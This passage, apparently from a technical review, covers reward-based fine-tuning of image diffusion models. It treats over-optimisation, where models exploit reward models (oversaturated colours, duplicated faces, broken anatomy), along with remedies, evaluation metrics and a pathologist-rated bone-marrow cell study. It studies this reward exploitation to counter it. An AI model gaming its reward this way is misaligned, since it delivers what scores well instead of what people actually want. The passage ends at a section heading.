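| Reward-weighted training | Marks, ratings or choices, usually to train a reward model | No | Low with a fixed dataset, higher when the model keeps generating new images | Small gains and overfitting on fixed data; loss of variety over many online rounds |
| Policy gradients | The same, or live ratings during training | No | High: many images per update, with every intermediate sample stored | Slow, noisy learning; over-optimisation without a KL penalty |
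| Reward backpropagation | Enough ratings to train a reward model | Yes | Few images and updates, but a lot of memory per image | Rapid over-optimisation and near-identical images |
| Preference pairs (DPO) | Choices between two images of the same prompt; likes and dislikes for Diffusion-KTO | No reward needed | No image generation with a fixed dataset; grows with the number of pairs | No feedback on new faults; copies biases in the raters' choices |

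## Measuring success when the model can exploit its reward

A fine-tuned model that gets higher rewards is not necessarily better, because the reward only estimates what people want. When the predicted reward keeps rising but human ratings of quality stall or fall, this is called over-optimisation or reward hacking.

### How over-optimisation develops

At first, the model's samples resemble the ones that people rated, and the reward model is fairly accurate on them. But training favours samples with a high predicted reward, which is the sum of real quality and the reward model's error. If quality and error vary independently and by the same amount, samples whose predicted reward is 2 points above average are, on average, only 1 point better in quality, and the other point is error. Images still improve at this stage, but in this example their quality rises half as fast as the predicted reward.

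As training continues, the diffusion model produces images unlike any that people rated. The reward model's scores become less accurate, and training reinforces whatever it overrates. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) adds that rule-based rewards fail in a simpler way. A program that checks whether a shop sign is spelled correctly doesn't assess anything else in the picture.

In the ideal solution of the fine-tuning problem, errors in the predicted reward have a larger effect when the KL penalty is weaker. Suppose that the base model generates two images equally often, but the worse one gets a predicted reward of 0.8 and the better one only 0.6. The worse image becomes about 1.5 times as likely as the better one with a KL penalty of weight $\alpha = 0.5$, and about 55 times as likely with $\alpha = 0.05$.

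### What happens to the images

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, tracked reward exploitation while training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium using Flow-GRPO without a KL penalty. Alongside the training reward, they computed a "gold score", the average score from three reward models not used in training, scaled so that the base model scores 1. When they trained the model to render text, text accuracy rose from 0.58 to 0.94, but the gold score fell to 0.88 and the GenEval score fell from 0.63 to 0.52. Lettering also filled more and more of each picture. Training on GenEval raised the GenEval score to 0.94 but lowered the gold score to 0.84. Training FLUX with DanceGRPO produced images with horizontal and vertical stripes.

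A third run used PickScore as the reward, and its gold score rose to 1.16. But the model generated almost the same face from any starting noise and gave bodies distorted proportions, and none of the three reward models in the gold score detected these flaws.

The faults depend partly on the reward. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained Janus-Pro on different rewards. Training on HPS gave vivid, oversaturated pictures, and the metrics began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. Training on an object detector gave plain scenes with the object in the middle. Every reward they tried also led to broken structure, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. Janus-Pro generates images token by token instead of by denoising, so these results may not carry over fully to diffusion models.

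Few papers compare rewards with human judgement across several methods. Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) did so in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*. They trained Stable Diffusion 2 with five methods on 1.5 million prompts from real users, using ImageReward as the reward, and then asked people to compare the images.

| Method | ImageReward | Predicted aesthetic quality | Rank by human preference |
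|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.170 | 5.783 | – |
| Their policy gradient | 0.845 | 5.918 | 1 |
| Reward-weighted training | 0.438 | 5.821 | 2 |
| DRaFT | 0.818 | 5.645 | 3 |
| ReFL | 1.290 | 5.845 | 4 |
| RAFT | 0.338 | 5.881 | 5 |

ReFL earned by far the highest reward but came fourth with the raters, because its images were full of excess detail and fine noise. Reward-weighted training came second with the raters, with a third of ReFL's reward. In Xu, Liu and colleagues' test, however, ReFL beat the base model and reward-weighted training lost to it. Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues trained each method until its reward stopped rising, which may have given ReFL more time to exploit ImageReward. Their own method won the comparison, so a replication by another group would be useful.

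### Penalties and early stopping

The oldest remedy for reward exploitation is to keep the fine-tuned model close to the base model. He, Ye and colleagues measured the downside of this when training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for a fixed number of steps. They checked quality with HPSv3, a reward model not used in training.

| Task and method | Training reward | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
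| Text: base model | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| Text: no penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 18.2 |
| Text: KL penalty | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.3 |
| Text: GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.6 |
| GenEval: base model | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| GenEval: no penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| GenEval: KL penalty | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GenEval: GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

The KL penalty prevented the damage but slowed learning. It can also limit how well the model learns abilities that the base model lacks. After training on pictures of one to nine objects, the model drew exactly ten objects 28% of the time without a penalty and 9% with a strong one, compared with 1% for the base model.

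GARDO applies the penalty only to images whose reward looks suspicious. For each image, it computes the share of the batch that the image beats on the training reward and subtracts the average share the image beats on two other reward models. An image that beats 95% of the batch on the training reward but only 25% on the others gets a value of 0.70. Only the images with the highest values, about a tenth of each batch, receive the penalty. GARDO also replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the trained model from time to time, so nothing limits the total distance from the base model.

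GARDO learned as fast as training without a penalty and did much less harm. On GenEval, though, its HPSv3 score was below the base model's and well below the score with the ordinary KL penalty. Its results on ImageReward and predicted aesthetic quality are weaker evidence, because GARDO uses those two reward models to select which images to penalise.

The form of the penalty matters too, because the exact KL penalty divides by the variance of the sampler's noise and so is weak at steps where the sampler adds a lot of noise. In *UniGRPO*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) found that grid-like artifacts appeared by step 250, even with a penalty strong enough to slow the reward's growth. They switched to the plain squared difference between the predicted velocities, which Fan, Shen and colleagues had used with reward weighting. Training then stayed stable and textures looked realistic, whereas a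 run without any penalty produced oversaturated textures. The comparison covers one base model, and the evidence on image quality consists of sample pictures.

Early stopping needs no change to the training method, but someone has to notice when the images begin to deteriorate. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2024) objects that this inspection doesn't scale. Plotting a second reward model's scores during training can replace some of the inspection, as long as that model can detect the deterioration.

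### Changing the updates themselves

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues looked for causes of over-optimisation in the training algorithm. Their method, TDPO-R, trains a small critic network to estimate a reward for every partially denoised image, and updates the diffusion model after each denoising step. It also resets the critic's active neurons at regular intervals, on the theory that these neurons overfit to early experience. Resetting the inactive neurons instead made over-optimisation worse.

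They tested TDPO-R by training on one reward and plotting another against it. At the same level of the training reward, TDPO-R did better on the other reward than DDPO, AlignProp or a version with a KL penalty instead of the resets. They also compared images with the same predicted aesthetic quality, about 7. The DDPO and AlignProp images shared the same style, kind of background and sunlight, while the TDPO-R images varied more. Comparing at equal reward is fairer than comparing after equal training time, since a slow method can look safe only because it has learned less.

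Wang, Liang and colleagues found a fault in the clipping of probability ratios that Flow-GRPO inherits from language models. Let $\Delta\mu$ be the old mean of a step minus the new one, $s$ the standard deviation of the noise that the sampler adds, and $z$ the random draw. The log of the ratio is then

$$\log \rho_t = -\frac{\|\Delta\mu\|^2}{2s^2} - \frac{\Delta\mu \cdot z}{s}.$$

The first term is never positive, so a typical ratio lies below 1. Steps that led to good images therefore almost never reach the upper limit, and training keeps raising their probability. GRPO-Guard removes the first term and multiplies the second by $s$, which centres the logarithm of the ratio on zero and makes its spread more even across steps. It also reduces the variation in update size between steps from about 20-fold to about 2.5-fold.

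With GRPO-Guard, the gold score rose from 0.84 to 0.89 on GenEval and from 0.88 to 0.99 on text, while training rewards stayed almost the same. People who compared 100 pairs of images preferred GRPO-Guard's for image quality and overall. GRPO-Guard also used a lower learning rate than Flow-GRPO, which may explain part of the difference. Liu, Ye and colleagues adopted the corrected ratio but still needed their velocity penalty. Wang, Liang and colleagues acknowledge that better clipping can't correct errors in the reward model.

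### Several rewards, and a reward for variety

Combining reward models helps if their errors differ. Hong and colleagues trained on HPS and the object detector together, and the results were steadier, but the overly strong colours and broken structures remained. To see why, they collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with visible artifacts, and checked whether each reward model scored the clean image higher. Counting ties as half, ImageReward did so for 68% of the pairs, the object detector for 58%, HPS for 53% and the aesthetic predictor for 42%. Averaging these models would therefore not reliably penalise artifacts such as an extra arm.

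They therefore added a reward for this one fault. They took about 200 example images, with and without artifacts, and had a program rewrite the question given to a general vision-language model until the model's answers separated the two groups. This reward was right for 80% of the test pairs, but it had an advantage over the other reward models because its example images were of the same general kind as those pairs. Adding it to HPS training raised an AI judge's realism rating from 0.45 to 0.58 and lowered its aesthetic rating from 0.61 to 0.55, as the colours became less extreme.

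Some qualities belong to a set of images and not to any single one. One portrait of a dentist can't show whether a model draws dentists with only one skin tone. Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues designed a reward for the whole set. For each prompt the model generates 16 images, and a classifier sorts them into four skin-tone groups. If $q_a$ is the share of images in group $a$, the reward is

$$r = -\sqrt{\sum_{a=1}^{4} \left( q_a - \tfrac{1}{4} \right)^2 }.$$

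Four images in each group give the best possible reward, 0. Sixteen images in one group give −0.87, and a split of 12, 2, 1 and 1 gives −0.58. The measure is noisy for small sets, so even a perfectly balanced model that generated each portrait independently would average about −0.2 with 16 images. Training reduced the imbalance (the reward without its minus sign) from 0.556 to 0.453 on prompts naming occupations, which is still far from balanced.

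The researchers also trained one model on three rewards together and compared it with models trained on each reward alone.

| Training reward | ImageReward | Object detection | Skin-tone imbalance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.273 | 0.098 | 0.567 |
| ImageReward | 0.783 | 0.114 | 0.659 |
| Object detection | 0.304 | 0.226 | 0.575 |
| Skin-tone balance | 0.093 | 0.076 | 0.479 |
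| All three | 0.701 | 0.182 | 0.499 |

Training on skin-tone balance alone made the images worse on ImageReward and object detection. The model trained on all three rewards achieved 84% of the gain on ImageReward of a model trained on that reward alone; the equivalent figures were 66% for object detection and 77% for skin-tone balance. Because all three measures were used as training rewards, none was left to test the joint model independently.

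Adding rewards can also slow learning. When He, Ye and colleagues trained on a reward that combined 80% text accuracy, 10% aesthetic quality and 10% ImageReward, text accuracy rose much more slowly than with GARDO. *SenseNova-U1.5* (2026) describes a way to avoid such conflicts, similar to that of Qwen-Image-2.0-RL. The developers trained separate expert models for aesthetics, text, infographics and editing, each with its own rewards, and then trained a single model to imitate all four.

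The most direct remedy is to have people rate the new images, so that the reward model can learn from the samples on which it has begun to fail. In HERO, a person marks every round of images, which limits it to small runs. A larger project could pause training, have people rate a few hundred current samples and retrain the reward model before continuing. Hong and colleagues' 200 examples suggest that a small set can be enough for one well-defined fault. None of the studies of over-optimisation above tested repeated rounds of new human ratings, so it is unknown how often a team would need them.

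### Asking people who did not train the model

The best evidence is a blinded comparison. Raters see an image from each model for the same prompt, in random order, without knowing which model made which. They should not be the people who supplied the training ratings, since a model can learn one group's habits. HERO's tests used the same people for both. The prompts should be new, and nobody should hand-pick the images.

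Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues met most of these conditions. They used 400 prompts, gave both models the same random seed and had five people judge each pair. But they based the raters' instructions on those of ImageReward, their training reward, so the new raters applied largely the same criteria.

The number of prompts limits how small a difference a comparison can detect. With 100 independent pairs, the 95% margin of error around a 50% win rate is about 10 percentage points, and with 400 it is about 5. Five votes on the same pair provide less information than one vote on each of five prompts, because the raters all see the same two images.

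Pairwise comparison also misses some faults. Each of the nearly identical faces from PickScore training might have won against the base model. To detect lost variety, raters have to see several images per prompt from each model. Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues, for example, showed sets of six portraits. To detect rare faults, experts have to inspect many single images and count the unacceptable ones.

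Between human tests, a reward model that was not used in training provides an inexpensive check. CRAFT, a method for medical images, similarly uses different judges for training and testing. A drop in the separate model's score is a strong warning, but a rise is weaker evidence of improvement because reward models often share training data and network designs, and so miss the same flaws. Ratings from ordinary users also can't be expected to reflect a pathologist's judgement.

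### Separating fidelity from variety

FID is sensitive to both poor quality and missing variety, so a single score doesn't show which has changed. It usually uses 2,048 features, and a few hundred images are too few to estimate the covariance of those features. FID may also get worse when people like the results, for instance if they prefer illustrations and the reference set contains photographs.

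Precision, recall and coverage measure image quality and diversity separately. All three compare feature vectors of images, usually taken from a network already trained to recognise photographs. Each real image is the centre of a ball whose radius is the distance to its $k$-th nearest real neighbour, with $k$ often 3 or 5. Generated images get balls in the same way, based on their generated neighbours.

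$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{generated images that lie in the ball of some real image}}{\text{all generated images}}$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{real images that lie in the ball of some generated image}}{\text{all real images}}$$

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{real images whose own ball contains a generated image}}{\text{all real images}}$$

Suppose 900 of 1,000 real images show common cells and 100 show a rare type, and a fine-tuned model draws perfect common cells but no rare ones. Precision would be close to 100%, while recall and coverage would be close to 90%. Reward-based training tends to push models to drop difficult types of images, because doing so raises the average reward.

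A single unusual real image can inflate precision because its ball is so large that bad generated images fall inside it. A single unusual generated image can inflate recall in the same way. Coverage avoids the recall problem because it draws balls only around real images. But one generated image is enough to cover a real one, so coverage barely falls when the model generates a type of image ten times less often. Even a perfect model scores slightly below 100% on coverage, leaving about one real image in 32 uncovered when the two sets are equally large and $k = 5$.

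None of the three detects copying, so a model that reproduced its training images exactly would score very well if those images were also the reference set. All three also depend on the network that extracts the features, and one trained on everyday photographs may give a cell with an impossible nucleus nearly the same features as a healthy one.

They can also miss a loss of variety within a prompt. If a model draws one fixed picture for each of 1,000 prompts, the whole set still looks varied. The test for this is to generate many images from one prompt and measure how much they differ. He, Ye and colleagues use the average over all pairs,

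$$\text{variety} = \text{average of } \left( 1 - \frac{e_i \cdot e_j}{\|e_i\|\,\|e_j\|} \right),$$

where $e_i$ is the feature vector of image $i$. It is 0 if all the vectors point the same way. Their table values are in hundredths, so the base model's 21.8 means an average distance of 0.218.

A high variety score isn't always good, since broken or irrelevant images also differ from one another. GARDO's variety bonus accounts for this by applying only to images that are better than average. It multiplies such an image's advantage by the distance to its nearest neighbour in the group. The bonus raised variety on GenEval from 20.0 to 25.0, above the base model's score. However, the bonus and the test use the same type of features, so this figure has the same weakness as testing on the training reward.

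### Testing synthetic training data

If the generated images are meant to train another system, such as a classifier, they should be judged by that classifier's accuracy on real cases, not by how attractive or plausible they look. A useful comparison is to train the same classifier on the real data alone, on the real data plus images from the base model, and on the real data plus the same number of images from the fine-tuned model. Only the difference in accuracy between the last two shows what the ratings contributed.

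The real test cases must be new to the generator as well as to the classifier. If the generator was trained on a patient's scans, its synthetic images can pass information about that patient to the classifier and inflate the result. In medicine, this means splitting the data by patient rather than by image.

Classifier accuracy is also an incomplete measure. An average can hide a failure on a rare disease, and a classifier may benefit from images that a doctor would reject if the faults don't affect the features it uses. Even flawless images may add nothing beyond what the real data contain. The test can therefore show that synthetic data are useful for one task, but not that the images are medically correct.

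### Whose judgement the reward encodes

Even a reward model without errors would only reproduce its raters' judgement under the instructions they received, and those instructions differ between studies. Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues told their raters that image quality usually matters more than matching the prompt. In their pairwise task for Qwen-Image-2.0, Xu, Gao and colleagues put matching the prompt first. A model could win under one set of instructions and lose under the other, and both results would count as "human preference".

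Rating instructions can also contain social norms. Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues' guidelines list someone eating noodles by hand as an example of low fidelity, alongside dogs with too many legs. A rater who follows the guidelines penalizes an unusual custom as if it were a drawing error.

Raters' tastes probably differ most on style. When Yang and colleagues sorted image pairs from Pick-a-Pic by the gap in predicted reward, pairs with large gaps often had an obvious mistake, such as a missing cat, while pairs with small gaps usually differed only in style. Training with a single reward applies one average taste in style to everyone's images.

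The clearest measured bias comes from Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues' joint experiment, where training on ImageReward alone raised skin-tone imbalance from 0.567 to 0.659, although nobody had asked for lighter or darker people. The results don't show whether the raters preferred certain skin tones or the model settled on one type of portrait that scored well. A test of preference alone would have missed the imbalance. The target of equal shares for four skin tones is also a choice, and a hospital that wants synthetic patients to match its own population would need different targets.

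Xu, Gao and colleagues' portrait reward raises the same issue more explicitly. Its raters judged facial attractiveness to capture "standards of human beauty". An evaluation of a model trained with such a reward should report who the raters were and how results differ between groups of people, because the average win rate can rise while the model gets worse for a minority.

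## Bone marrow images rated by a pathologist

In 2023, Sun and colleagues repeated Lee and colleagues' three steps with a pathologist as the rater. They knew of no earlier work that had built clinical knowledge into a medical image generator. They hoped hospitals could share synthetic cell images where privacy rules restrict real patient data, and that such images could enlarge datasets on rare diseases. Both uses require cells that are biologically correct as well as realistic.

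### Sixteen cell types and a small diffusion model

Bone marrow contains blood cells at every stage of development, and specialists count the different types when they diagnose blood cancers. The study used images of single cells, 64 by 64 pixels each, from digitised marrow slides. Pathologists who specialise in blood had agreed on the type of every cell. There were 16 types, including several stages in the development of red blood cells and of neutrophils, the most common white blood cells. Each type had 128 training images and 32 test images, for totals of 2,048 and 512. All the slides showed normal marrow, so the study didn't test whether the method works for diseased cells.

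The base model was a diffusion model conditioned on cell type. Sun and colleagues used cell types instead of text prompts because existing image-text networks represented the names of marrow cells poorly. They had also tried larger and older kinds of generator. Stable Diffusion, fine-tuned on the same images, produced cells in an artistic style that an expert couldn't recognise as real marrow. A latent diffusion model produced attractive cells, but most were of the wrong type.

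### 3,936 images and seven criteria

The base model generated 3,936 images of cells, and a pathologist marked each one plausible or implausible for its intended cell type. The pathologist considered seven features: cell size, the shape and size of the nucleus, the proportion of the cell that the nucleus fills, the colour and consistency of the cytoplasm, the pattern of DNA in the nucleus, granules, and other inclusions.

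A cell's correct appearance depends on its type. Young cells usually have a larger nucleus relative to their size than mature ones. Granules should be small and pale in a neutrophil, large and orange-pink in an eosinophil, and large and dark purple in a basophil. The pathologist rejected one generated eosinophil because its nucleus should have had two lobes, and one red blood cell because it wasn't red enough.

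The pathologist rated an image implausible if it violated even one criterion, and didn't record which one. Sun and colleagues chose this simple format because expert time limited how many images they could use. At ten seconds per image, the ratings would have taken about 11 hours. The drawback is that the reward model had to infer whether a rejected cell had the wrong nucleus, the wrong colour or both.

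The pathologist accepted 1,484 of the images, a plausibility rate of 38%. The rate ranged from 14% for basophils to 55% for polychromatophilic erythrocytes, which are almost mature red blood cells.

### A reward model that knows the cell types

The reward model builds on ResNeXt-50, a standard image-recognition network, which Sun and colleagues had first trained to classify cell types. They took the network's features for an image, added the intended cell type, and trained a small second network to predict the pathologist's mark. With $y = 1$ for implausible, $y = 0$ for plausible and $\Gamma_\phi$ for the prediction, the loss is

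$$L(\phi) = \sum_{\text{generated}} \big( y - \Gamma_\phi(x_0, c) \big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{\text{real}} \big( y - \Gamma_\phi(x_0, c) \big)^2.$$

The second sum uses the real training images, each paired with a random cell type. If the type is wrong, the pair counts as implausible. A real monocyte labeled "basophil" therefore teaches the reward model that even a realistic cell is implausible under the wrong label. Lee and colleagues used wrong prompts for the same purpose, and neither method needs extra ratings.

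A type drawn at random from 16 is correct one time in 16, so only about 128 of the 2,048 real images would have kept their correct type. If the network can distinguish real images from generated ones, it may therefore learn that real-looking cells are usually implausible. Giving half of the real images their correct type would have reduced this risk. Judging by the classifier results below, the real images still seem to have helped.

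### The weight has to be plausibility

Fine-tuning used the reward-weighted loss from Lee and colleagues' experiment, including its real-data term. The published formula weights each generated image by the reward model's output $\Gamma_\phi$, but the paper codes implausible images as 1, so the formula as written would train the model to imitate the least plausible images most strongly. For the method to work as described, the weight has to be the predicted plausibility, $1 - \Gamma_\phi$.

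Suppose that 38% of the base model's cells are plausible, and that the reward model predicts a plausibility of 0.9 for those and 0.1 for the rest. Ideal training without real data would raise the plausible share to about 85% with the correct weight and lower it to about 6% with the weight as written. The error is probably only in the notation, because Sun and colleagues elsewhere describe the reward model as predicting whether a pathologist would call an image plausible, and the fine-tuned model improved a great deal.

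Training was offline: the study's public code, AlaaLab's *pathologist-in-the-loop*, uses the reward model to rate a fixed set of generated images and saves the rewards to a file before fine-tuning begins. The diffusion model never receives ratings or rewards for its new outputs.

The real-data term has a more direct effect here than in Lee and colleagues' experiment, because real and generated cells share the same 16 conditions. The ideal distribution for basophils is therefore a mixture of reweighted generated basophils and real ones. Sun and colleagues don't report the weight of the real-data term, so the mixture's proportions are unknown.

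### From 21% to 75% plausible

For the main test, the base model and the fine-tuned model each generated 400 new images, 25 per cell type. An expert pathologist accepted 21% of the base model's images as plausible and 75% of the fine-tuned model's. The rate rose for every cell type, but by very different amounts.

| Cell type | Base model, original ratings | Base model, final test | Fine-tuned model, final test |
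|---|---|---|---|
| Basophil | 14% | 16% | 100% |
| Mature red blood cell | 47% | 20% | 96% |
| Pronormoblast (earliest red-cell stage) | 38% | 44% | 96% |
| Myeloid blast (earliest neutrophil stage) | 54% | 20% | 84% |
| Myelocyte (intermediate neutrophil stage) | 51% | 8% | 56% |
| Mature eosinophil | 24% | 24% | 52% |
| Monocyte | 32% | 12% | 40% |
| All 16 types | 38% | 21% | 75% |

These figures are rough because there were 25 images per type. The monocyte rate of 40%, for example, has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points. The difference between basophils and monocytes is still far too large to be due to chance.

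Basophils improved the most even though the pathologist had accepted only 29 of them in the original ratings. Reweighting alone is unlikely to explain this, because even if the true share of plausible basophils after training were 88% instead of 100%, plausible basophils would have needed an average weight roughly 40 times that of implausible ones. Further training on the 128 real basophils may explain part of the improvement.

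### Why the base model's rate fell

The pathologist rated 38% of the base model's images plausible in the original ratings but 21% in the final test, although both sets of images should come from the same model. At the original rates for each cell type, the pathologist would have accepted about 149 of the 400 test images, but the actual number was 84. The gap is too large to be explained by chance. The mix of cell types doesn't explain it either, since weighting all types equally only lowers the original figure to 37%.

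The change was uneven across cell types. The rate fell by 43 points for myelocytes and 34 for myeloid blasts, but stayed level or rose slightly for basophils, mast cells, mature eosinophils and two early red-cell stages. A stricter standard in the final test is a natural explanation, but perhaps the pathologist had become stricter about particular types rather than all of them. The test may also have had a different rater, or the base model's cells may have looked worse next to the fine-tuned model's better ones.

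People sometimes widen a category when its members become rarer, so a rater who sees fewer bad images may start to reject borderline ones. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) tested this with 21 medical professionals, most of them laboratory technologists. They had to identify blasts, immature white cells that are often a sign of leukaemia when they appear in the blood. The share of blasts fell from 50% to 20% during the session, but when the professionals got no feedback, their standard barely changed. In the bone marrow test, the share of implausible images across both models was 52%, compared with 62% in the original ratings. This change is much smaller than the one in the blast study, so the effect probably doesn't explain the gap.

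Disagreement between experts is a more likely cause if the raters were different people. The images in Lyu and colleagues' experiment came with labels from three specialists in blood pathology, who all agreed on only 547 of 748 images. Pairs of specialists agreed on 82% on average. They only had to decide whether a cell was a blast. Judging a generated cell against seven criteria leaves more room for disagreement.

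Sun and colleagues don't report whether the same pathologist did both rounds of rating, or whether the rater knew which model had produced each image. A rater who knew might have been too harsh on the base model and too generous to the fine-tuned one. If the whole 17-point drop came from such harshness, and the rater was equally generous to the fine-tuned model, the corrected rates would be 38% for the base model and 58% for the fine-tuned one. The improvement would shrink from 54 points to 20, still far more than chance would produce in samples of this size.

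The test also contained no real images. At 64 by 64 pixels, a pathologist would probably reject some real cells too. The fine-tuned model's 75% acceptance rate would be nearly perfect if the rate for real cells were 80%, but far below it if that rate were 98%. Including 100 real cells would have given an estimate of that rate with little extra work, and made it harder for the rater to guess where each image came from.

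Even if the rater were blinded, the test would mainly measure how well the model had learned one person's standards. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluator acts as the reward function.

### Closer to real cells, and perhaps more varied

Sun and colleagues also computed precision, recall and coverage, which compare generated images with real ones. To test whether a pathologist was needed, they included a model trained with automatic feedback. They trained a classifier to recognise cell types and added the gradient of its log-probability for the intended type to the training objective. This feedback favours cells that the classifier easily recognises as the intended type.

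| Model | Precision | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.1% | 52.0% | 57.0% |
| Automatic feedback | 74.8% | 43.9% | 61.3% |
| Pathologist's feedback | 81.0% | 56.7% | 84.6% |

Automatic feedback raised precision but lowered recall. A likely reason is that a classifier is most confident about typical cells, so its gradient pushes the model away from unusual ones.

All three measures improved with the pathologist's feedback. Sun and colleagues interpret the higher recall and coverage as a gain in diversity, which they hadn't asked the pathologist to judge. But correcting malformed cells can increase coverage even if the outputs become no more varied. Recall rose by only 5 points, though malformed cells may have inflated the base model's recall. The figures therefore give little sign that fine-tuning reduced variety, but they are weaker evidence that it increased variety.

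### Training a classifier on generated cells

Sun and colleagues next evaluated the generated images without relying on anyone's opinion of them. They trained a classifier on 128 generated images of each cell type and tested it on the 512 real test images. They repeated this with images from each version of the generator and with the real training images.

The F1 score summarises the results. For each cell type, it combines the share of cells of that type that the classifier finds with the share of its guesses for that type that are correct. A perfect classifier scores 100. The last column of the table follows from the published accuracy figures, which are between 95% and 97% because each type is scored as a separate yes-or-no question and "no" is usually the right answer.

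| Source of the training images | F1 | Real test cells classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60.3 | 314 of 512 (61%) |
| Automatic feedback | 63.5 | 331 (65%) |
| Pathologist's feedback, reward model without real images | 71.8 | 365 (71%) |
| Pathologist's feedback, full reward model | 75.8 | 387 (76%) |
| Real images | 79.0 | 405 (79%) |

The pathologist's feedback closed 83% of the gap in F1 between the base model and real data, compared with 17% for automatic feedback. With 512 test images, the margin of error on a difference between two classifiers is roughly 5 or 6 percentage points. The 14-point improvement over the base model is well outside that margin, but the smaller differences, including the one between the full method and real data, are not.

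Results may also vary between training runs, and the paper gives only one figure for each row. In a separate comparison of possible base models, the same kind of diffusion model had an F1 of 56.8 instead of 60.3. If that difference is due to chance in training, then chance can change F1 by more than the entire gain from automatic feedback.

The reward model and the test classifier share the ResNeXt-50 architecture, which could make the result look better than it is. Fine-tuning favours cells whose features in one ResNeXt-50 look right for their type. Those cells may be unusually easy for a second ResNeXt-50 to learn from, while another kind of classifier might benefit less. Still, the test classifier had to recognise real cells, so the generated images must have contained useful information about them. Repeating the test with a different architecture would show how much of the gain depends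 on the shared one.

The shared training task may matter more than the shared architecture. The reward model learned to classify cell types before it was trained on the pathologist's ratings, so some of the improvement could come from that earlier training teaching the generator to draw more recognisable cells. The small gain from automatic feedback seems to be evidence against this, but the two methods used their feedback differently in training. A fairer comparison would use the classifier's confidence as the weight in the same reward-weighted loss.

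Sun and colleagues don't report whether any patient's cells appear in both the training and test images. If so, all the results could be too high, including those for real data. The comparison between the base and fine-tuned models should be less affected, because both models learned from the same real images.

Matching the real training set is also a modest target, because that set had only 2,048 images. *DeepHeme, a high-performance, generalizable deep ensemble for bone marrow morphometry* (2025) trained a later classifier of marrow cells on 30,394 real images from 40 patients, then tested it on 10 other patients and on patients from a second hospital. A hospital with that many real images has little need for synthetic ones that almost match 2,048 real ones. The study of generated cells also never trained a classifier on real and generated cells together, so it doesn't show whether adding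 generated cells would improve on real data alone.

Synthetic cells would be more useful to a hospital that can't share its real ones. Such a hospital would also want to know whether the generator copies its training images. Copying is a real possibility, since there are only 128 real cells per type and fine-tuning trains on them further. None of the reported tests would reveal it, because a copied cell would look plausible and make good training data.

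### How many ratings were needed

Sun and colleagues trained reward models on 0%, 10%, 50% and 100% of the pathologist's ratings, fine-tuned the diffusion model with each, and repeated the classifier test. Performance rose with the number of ratings, and 10% already gave a clear improvement. That 10% is about 394 images, or 25 per cell type, which a pathologist could rate in just over an hour at ten seconds each.

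This result suggests that expert feedback is feasible for small research groups, but the evidence is a graph, without a table of values or repeated runs. The reward model also started with features from a network that could already classify marrow cells, so a team without such a network would probably need more ratings.

The experiment does help separate the effect of the ratings from that of the extra training on real images, which is part of fine-tuning and might improve the generator on its own. The ideal comparison would be with a model that had the same extra training but no ratings, and it isn't clear whether the 0% case is such a model or just the base model. But the models with 10% and 100% of the ratings appear to differ only in how many ratings the reward model was trained on. If the improvement from 10% to 100% is real, the ratings themselves made a difference.

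### Teaching the model two kinds of neutrophil

The last experiment used ratings to add a distinction missing from the original labels. The dataset had a single class for mature neutrophils, but doctors often need to separate band neutrophils, which are slightly younger and have a horseshoe-shaped nucleus, from segmented neutrophils, whose nucleus has several lobes. A high share of band cells can be a sign of acute infection.

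The pathologist sorted generated neutrophils into the two subtypes, and Sun and colleagues trained a second network to predict these labels. They then fine-tuned the diffusion model on the sum of a plausibility loss and a subtype loss. Afterwards, a user could choose which subtype the model generated.

The model only partly learned to distinguish the new subtypes. Accuracy in a test was 71.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. The published precision and recall are consistent with a test on 64 images of each kind, with 53 correct for one and 39 for the other.

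Both nucleus shapes are normal in mature neutrophils, so the base model was probably already generating both, and the ratings taught it which name goes with each. Teaching a model to draw a cell it has never produced, such as a leukaemia cell missing from the training data, would be much harder, and the experiment gives no evidence that ratings alone could do it.

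## Later medical image studies: checklists, AI judges and doctors

For the bone marrow study, a pathologist marked 3,936 images of a single tissue. Few hospitals could repeat that for twenty skin diseases or every finding on a chest X-ray. Later studies have tried to use less expert time. In one approach, specialists describe what a disease looks like, and an AI judge (a vision-language model that rates samples in place of a person) checks each generated image against the description. Other researchers have replaced ratings with automatic rewards. A few still ask doctors about individual images but keep the questions simple.

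### Dermatologists write a checklist and GPT-4o applies it

In *Doctor Approved*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed the checklist approach for skin diseases in a method called MAGIC. Dermatologists wrote a five-item checklist for each of 20 conditions, covering the lesions' location, type, shape and size, colour, and texture. The checklist for erythema multiforme, a skin reaction, includes bull's-eye lesions with concentric rings. Many of the colour items describe light and dark skin separately.

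The researchers first fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 3,100 real photographs from Fitzpatrick17k, a public dataset with a wide range of skin tones. The model then altered existing photographs by adding some noise to a photograph of one disease and removing the noise using a prompt for another. For example, this could turn a photograph of sarcoidosis into one of lupus while leaving most of the face or hand unchanged.

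During training, the current model generated pairs of images, and GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, answered yes or no to each checklist item for each image. If neither image met more than two items, both counted as bad. If they tied at three or more, both counted as good. Otherwise, the image that met more items won. Of the 1,024 pairs GPT-4o judged, one image won in 397, both counted as good in 295 and both counted as bad in 332.

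### Reward weighting against DPO on the same feedback

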